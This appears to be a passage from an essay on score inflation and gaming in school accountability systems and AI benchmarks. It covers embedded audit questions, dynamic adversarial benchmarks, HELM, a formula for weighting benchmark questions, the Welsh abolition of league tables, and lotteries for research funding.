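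### Checks hidden inside the test

The national assessment works well as an audit of American state tests partly because each pupil answers only a small part of a large pool of questions. It can therefore cover more of a subject than a test that every pupil must finish in one sitting. But no school receives a result, so the assessment cannot show whether a particular school's scores are inflated. Koretz and Béguin (2010), in *Self-Monitoring Assessments for Educational Accountability Systems*, add that it covers only three grades, and not every year.

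Soon after No Child Left Behind became law, a panel advised that any growth at all on the national assessment should be enough to confirm a state's reported growth. Even Kentucky's heavily inflated gains in mathematics would have passed by that rule. Koretz and Béguin object that the panel excused gaps between state and national results caused by things like question format, which usually have nothing to do with what pupils are supposed to learn.

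They propose putting audit questions in the high-stakes test itself. Some would cover parts of the curriculum that the test normally leaves out, and others would ask about familiar material in an unfamiliar way. For example, if the graphs on a state's test always slope upwards and cross the vertical axis above zero, an audit question could show one that slopes downwards. A pupil who understands linear equations should be able to handle both. If the gap between scores on ordinary and audit questions grows over the years, or is much wider in some schools than in others, score inflation is a likely reason.

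The difficulty is when to introduce the audit questions.

| When the audit questions appear | Advantage | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| From the first year | They share a scale with the other questions | Designers do not yet know which patterns teachers will exploit, and teachers may learn to spot the audit questions |
| From the first year, in sets that alternate | Teachers find them harder to predict | Designers need several sets that differ from one another |
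| After a few years | Designers can aim at coaching they have seen | The inflation that has already happened is hard to measure |
| After a few years, with a trial in another state | It can recover the original scale | It is expensive, and pupils elsewhere may not try |

(A fifth design combines the first and third.)

Audit questions added late can miss earlier score inflation because states repeat some questions to compare one year's test with the next. Suppose 60% of pupils answer a repeated question correctly in the first year and 70% in the third. The usual method treats the whole rise as greater ability, even if half of it came from coaching. When pupils then struggle with a new audit question, the method overestimates the question's difficulty instead of detecting the inflation. Designers can still compare schools with one another, since that doesn't require the original scale.

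*Auditing for Score Inflation Using Self-Monitoring Assessments* (2016) reports the first three trials, all with mathematics tests. The trials tested whether audit questions could detect inflation that earlier work had documented, and in many comparisons they did. The gap between ordinary and audit questions was related to school poverty and to whether a pupil had scored just below the pass mark the year before, both of which earlier research had linked to test preparation. A number of other comparisons found nothing, so designers do not yet know how to write audit questions that work reliably. Koretz and Béguin also hoped that audit questions would discourage narrow teaching, but the trials did not test that.

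### Tests that keep changing

The simplest way to make a benchmark less predictable is to keep its questions secret. Akhtar and colleagues had too few private benchmarks to tell whether secrecy delays saturation. Saturation is a poor measure of whether secrecy works anyway, because models that have learned arithmetic will also score near the top of a secret arithmetic test. Secrecy helps distinguish learning from memorisation, as when some but not all developers' models scored lower on Scale AI's unpublished problems than on published ones.

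Organisers can also keep replacing the questions. According to *Meta-Benchmarks for Financial-Services LLM Evaluation* (2026), LiveBench adds problems every month from recent programming and mathematics contests. Its top scores still bunched together, so monthly renewal may protect against memorisation without helping to separate the best models.

Replacing tests also takes work. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a review of failures in AI evaluation, points out that people have to write each new test, persuade others to use it and agree on how to run it. The review draws no conclusion about whether benchmarks are losing their usefulness faster than they used to, because that would take dated score histories and an agreed definition of when a test stops being useful. Akhtar and colleagues advise organisers to decide at the outset when they will revise or retire a benchmark.

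A more ambitious way to renew a benchmark is to build it from models' mistakes. *Dynabench* (2021) describes a website where people try to write questions that fool the best current model. Developers train a better model on the questions that succeed, and people try to fool that model in the next round. In an earlier project of this kind, people in the later rounds fooled the model less than one time in ten.

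*A Theory of Dynamic Benchmarks* (Shirali, Abebe and Hardt, 2022) models how much such a process can reduce errors. In the model, developers train the best system they can on the current data, but it still gets a share of cases, ε, wrong. People then find all the cases the system gets wrong, and the organisers mix these into the data for the next round. After three rounds, the three systems vote on each answer. If the first data were reasonably representative, the vote has an error of about ε², ignoring constant factors, so an ε of 10% becomes roughly 1%. The vote fails only when at least two systems are wrong about the same case, which is unusual because each system has trained on its predecessors' mistakes.

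After that, progress can stop. Shirali and colleagues proved that for some problems the error stays at around ε² however many rounds the organisers run, because later systems fail on examples that earlier ones got right. After nine rounds, for example, the data might consist of ten equal batches, and a system with an error of 10% could get all of one batch wrong, even if an earlier system had got that batch right.

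The proof covers the worst case, but simulations on two popular datasets also stalled after a few rounds. Disagreement about the right answers makes this worse, because as systems improve, more of their apparent mistakes are examples that people mislabelled, and a process that collects mistakes fills up with them. A two-level design, in which organisers run several of these processes and feed the combined result into another, reduces the error to about ε³ but is much harder to organise.

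*Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit* (2021) reports a real trial that lasted longer, with 20 rounds of 550 new sentences each. The researchers stopped when the models' performance began to level off. People found the updated model harder and harder to fool, while their success against a model that never changed stayed about the same. The rounds were small, so 20 of them may correspond to only a few rounds in the theory.

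### Adding more measures

The Every Student Succeeds Act added a measure of school quality to American states' accountability systems, but NCIEA (2026), a non-profit that advises states on testing, thinks the act changed less than it seemed to, because states still mostly measure pupils' results, combine them into a label for each school, and rely on publicity and on ordering schools to improve. NEPC's *Educational Accountability 3.0* (2023), from a policy centre at the University of Colorado, recommends a wider set of indicators, assessments that match good teaching, and more say for local communities.

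An extra measure protects a neglected subject only if it measures that subject. Measuring absence, for example, gives schools a new reason to call parents but no new reason to teach history. Some states counted science results as the extra measure, which should do more for science lessons but nothing for music. Schools can also game the new measures, because Campbell's law applies to attendance records as well as tests.

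In Reardon and colleagues' figures, the gap between state and national scores has grown about as fast since 2015 as over the whole period since 2009. If federal penalties had been the main cause of score inflation, it might have slowed once the act removed them. But states still attach their own consequences to results, and nobody knows what the gap would have been under the old law. Surveys of lesson time would show more directly whether teaching has broadened.

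The best-known AI counterpart is *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (HELM), a 2022 Stanford University project by Percy Liang, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues. They tested 30 models under the same conditions and reported accuracy alongside six other qualities, including social bias, speed and whether a model's confidence matched how often it was right. Before HELM, the average model had results for 18% of the project's core tests, and HELM raised this to 96%. Akhtar and colleagues suggest that this kind of evaluation may hold up better than a single score, but they did not measure this.

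HELM made it much easier to compare models on several qualities, but there is little sign that it changed what companies chose to report. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* found that few of the recent commercial releases it looked at included any test of social bias. A company can ignore a measure that its customers don't ask about, whereas a school cannot opt out of its state's indicators. The extra scores may also add less information than they appear to, because scores on many benchmarks are correlated.

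### Weighting questions by their value

Most benchmarks give every question the same weight. Haupt, Hartenstein and colleagues (2026), in *Welfare, Improvability, and Variance*, used Holmstrom and Milgrom's theory to work out what the weights should be if a laboratory will respond to them. A designer publishes a score, the laboratory spends money to raise it, and the designer chooses the weights that leave society best off after counting the laboratory's costs. The answer is

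v* = (M + rΣ)⁻¹Mw

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| v* | The best weights, one for each question |
| w | How much society gains when models get better at each question |
| M | How far scores rise for a given cost, and which questions improve together |
| Σ | How much scores vary by luck, for example between two training runs of the same model |
| r | How much the laboratory dislikes that risk |

M and Σ are tables of numbers (matrices), and the raised −1 is the equivalent of dividing by one. With a single question, M becomes a number x and Σ becomes a number s. A weight of v then leads the laboratory to raise its score by xv, which costs it ½xv². The risk costs it another ½rsv². The designer therefore wants to maximise

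xwv − ½xv² − ½rsv²

A slightly larger v stops being worthwhile when xw = xv + rsv, which gives

v* = xw/(x + rs)

The table works this out for four invented questions, with r set at 1.

| Question | Value w | Ease of improvement x | Luck s | Best weight v* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to improve, steady score | 1 | 4 | 1 | 0.8 |
| Easy to improve, erratic score | 1 | 4 | 4 | 0.5 |
| Hard to improve, erratic score | 1 | 1 | 4 | 0.2 |
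| The same, but three times as valuable | 3 | 1 | 4 | 0.6 |

If luck played no part, each question would count for what it is worth. Luck reduces a question's weight, especially when results on it are hard to improve. The last question is worth three times as much as the first but gets a smaller weight, because rewarding it would expose the laboratory to a lot of risk for little progress. A designer who followed the formula would therefore still favour goals on which progress is reliable, which is one of the complaints critics make about benchmarks.

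The full formula can also give weight to a worthless question because its score reflects work that improves a valuable one. Suppose the same training improves two questions equally and only the first has any value, but luck affects the first question's score four times as much (s = 4 against 1, with every entry of M equal to 1). The best weights are then 0.11 for the valuable question and 0.44 for the worthless one. The worthless question gets more weight because luck affects its score less, which makes it a more reliable measure of the work the designer wants.

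Haupt and colleagues then audited OLMES, a collection of widely used multiple-choice tests that includes MMLU. To judge the value of the questions, they used a survey that asked 1,500 workers which tasks they wanted AI to do and where they wanted to stay involved. A language model matched each question to the kinds of work it resembled. Only about 6% of the matches, by weight, were to activities where workers welcomed both automation and assistance, and more than a quarter were to activities where they wanted little or no AI. In a sample of 317 questions, all 52 mathematics questions scored lower on both counts than at least one general-knowledge question.

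The audit compared versions of a small model that had received different amounts of each kind of training, to see how easily scores on each question could be improved. For half the questions, the cheapest way to raise the score was to train the model on more example answers. Trial and error with rewards was cheapest for about a third, and more general training on text for 14%. Questions in the last group typically cost 29 times as much to improve as those in the first. Weighting all questions equally may therefore push laboratories towards whatever they can fix with more examples. The audit also found that tests whose wrong answers were designed to fool weaker models, such as HellaSwag, gave more erratic results.

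Haupt and colleagues never calculate v* for these questions. They estimate value, ease and luck separately, using small models that may behave differently from the leading ones. Their measure of value counts only what workers want, and they acknowledge that it leaves out consumers, students, scientists and safety. Mathematics might score much higher if the measure included scientists. The formula also doesn't account for valuable work that no question covers, so it addresses narrowing among scored skills but not the neglect of unscored ones. It assumes a single designer, whereas real laboratories choose which benchmarks to publish.

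*Meta-Benchmarks for Financial-Services LLM Evaluation* uses a simpler rule, which gives a benchmark less weight once it stops separating the best recent models. Its designers expect this to reduce the weight of contaminated benchmarks as well as saturated ones. That will work if every developer has trained on the questions, but if only some have, contamination spreads the scores out and the rule could give the benchmark more weight.

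Schools have also reweighted their measures, usually by counting each pupil's progress instead of the share who pass. The Indian bonuses were based on progress, and pupils at every starting level gained. But the experiment compared the bonuses with no bonuses, so it does not show how much of the gain came from measuring progress.

### Wales without league tables

Newspapers in both England and Wales at first published league tables that ranked secondary schools by the share of pupils who got at least five good passes at GCSE, the exams that pupils take at 16. In July 2001 the new Welsh government, which disliked running public services like a market, announced that it would stop publishing the tables, while England continued. Pupils in both countries still sat the same exams, which mattered as much as ever for their futures.

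Burgess, Wilson and Worth (2010), in *A natural experiment in school accountability*, compared England and Wales before and after the change. They left out pupils who had already chosen their GCSE subjects when the government made its announcement. Relative to England, the average Welsh pupil's results fell by 1.92 GCSE grades in total, or about two grades in a single subject, and the share of Welsh pupils with five good passes fell by 3.4 percentage points.

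These effects amount to 0.09 and 0.07 standard deviations, small by the usual standard. Burgess and colleagues still consider them sizeable, because a school would have to cut class sizes by about 30%, by optimistic estimates, to achieve as much, and publishing a table costs very little. The top quarter of schools showed no effect. Tes' *Abolishing league tables impacts results* reports that pupils in the weakest quarter fell three grades behind. In Texas, too, pupils benefited when their school was at risk of the lowest rating.

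Other changes do not easily explain the fall. The frequency of school inspections did not change in Wales relative to England, and Burgess and colleagues found no private website that had replaced the tables. Wales did change some lower-stakes tests for younger children at about the same time. The reform also did not remove all public information about results, because schools could still publish their own. In Cardiff, 12 of 17 secondary schools did so, and the other five had markedly worse results.

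It is harder to say whether Welsh pupils learned less. Burgess and colleagues found similar falls in the figure newspapers used for their rankings and in one the government had not published, so schools had not simply been gaming the headline figure. But both figures come from GCSEs, not from an audit test. If English schools were inflating their GCSE results under pressure, Wales would fall behind in the same way without its pupils learning any less.

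The nearest thing to an audit is the Programme for International Student Assessment (PISA), which tests samples of 15-year-olds in many countries. The University of Bristol, where Burgess and colleagues worked, pointed out that Welsh scores in reading, mathematics and science all fell after 2006, both in absolute terms and relative to England's. This suggests that the decline was real. However, Wales did not have its own PISA results until 2006, so PISA can't show whether the gap opened when the tables ended.

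Burgess and colleagues also could not tell whether Welsh schools used their freedom to teach more broadly, because they had data only on examinations. They mention the possibility that schools would pay more attention to wider goals. Critics had also blamed the tables for separating richer and poorer pupils, since well-off parents could use them to find the best schools. Burgess and colleagues found no consistent change in how pupils of different ability or income were spread across Welsh schools.

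England is now reducing the pressure in a more limited way. Its Curriculum and Assessment Review, led by the education researcher Becky Francis, reported in November 2025. It recommended keeping the national tests for 11-year-olds, cutting the time spent on GCSE exams by at least 10%, and dropping the English Baccalaureate, a measure of how many pupils take and pass a set of academic subjects that excludes the arts. The government agreed to drop the measure. If it had been crowding out art and music, more pupils should choose them once it is gone, but schools will not start teaching the revised curriculum until 2028. Wales will be a poor comparison this time because it has been changing its own curriculum and GCSEs.

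AI research has had no reform quite like the Welsh one, since even the closure of Papers With Code left the benchmarks in place. Reviewers for the main natural language processing conferences are told not to reject a paper merely because it doesn't beat the best existing result. But researchers in the field whom Sadeghi and colleagues interviewed still felt pressure from reviewers, so the advice evidently hasn't been enough.

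### Room for work without a score

Lotfi and colleagues worry about ideas that become useful only years later, so they want conferences to run several rankings side by side. Suppose reviewers give three papers marks out of ten. Paper A gets 6 for novelty and 9 for benchmark results, paper B gets 9 and 3, and paper C gets 7 and 7. A conference with room for two papers would accept A and C if it averaged the marks, but A and B if it took the best paper from each ranking. The second method rejects C even though its average is higher than B's, and no conference has tested whether papers like B go on to matter more than papers like C.

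*Transactions on Machine Learning Research* (TMLR), a journal founded in 2022, already does part of this. Its reviewers judge papers on whether they are correct and of interest, and do not require great novelty or a record score. The journal's survival shows that researchers will write and review for it, but not that it has widened the field, because they might have done the same work anyway and published it elsewhere.

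Lotfi and colleagues' own example of neglected work shows how hard it is to measure the value of protection. Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber published the LSTM, a neural network with a form of memory, in 1997. It attracted little attention for about a decade and later powered voice assistants. But an ordinary journal published it without any special protection. The LSTM seems to have lacked people and money to develop it, which a new journal would not have supplied.

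Their other suggestion is to draw lots among papers of similar quality once reviewers have removed the weak ones. Reviewers short of time tend to rely on things that are easy to check, such as benchmark scores, and when they all do so they err in the same direction. A lottery would at least stop those errors from deciding close cases. Chance already plays a large part in which papers are accepted. In 2021 NeurIPS gave 882 submissions to two separate committees, and one committee rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted.

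Some research funders already use lotteries. Since 2013, New Zealand's Health Research Council has used one to choose among suitable applications for its Explorer grants, which fund unconventional ideas. Liu and colleagues (2020) surveyed the council's applicants in *The acceptability of using a lottery to allocate research funding*. Of the respondents, 63% accepted a lottery for Explorer grants, but only 40% accepted one for other kinds of grants. The survey provides evidence of how fair applicants consider lotteries, but little evidence of whether lotteries lead to more varied research.

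But a lottery could help answer that question. Winners and losers differ only by luck, so a funder that followed both groups for ten years could see whether the money led people to work on more unusual problems. It could also count how many of the unusual ideas proved useful.
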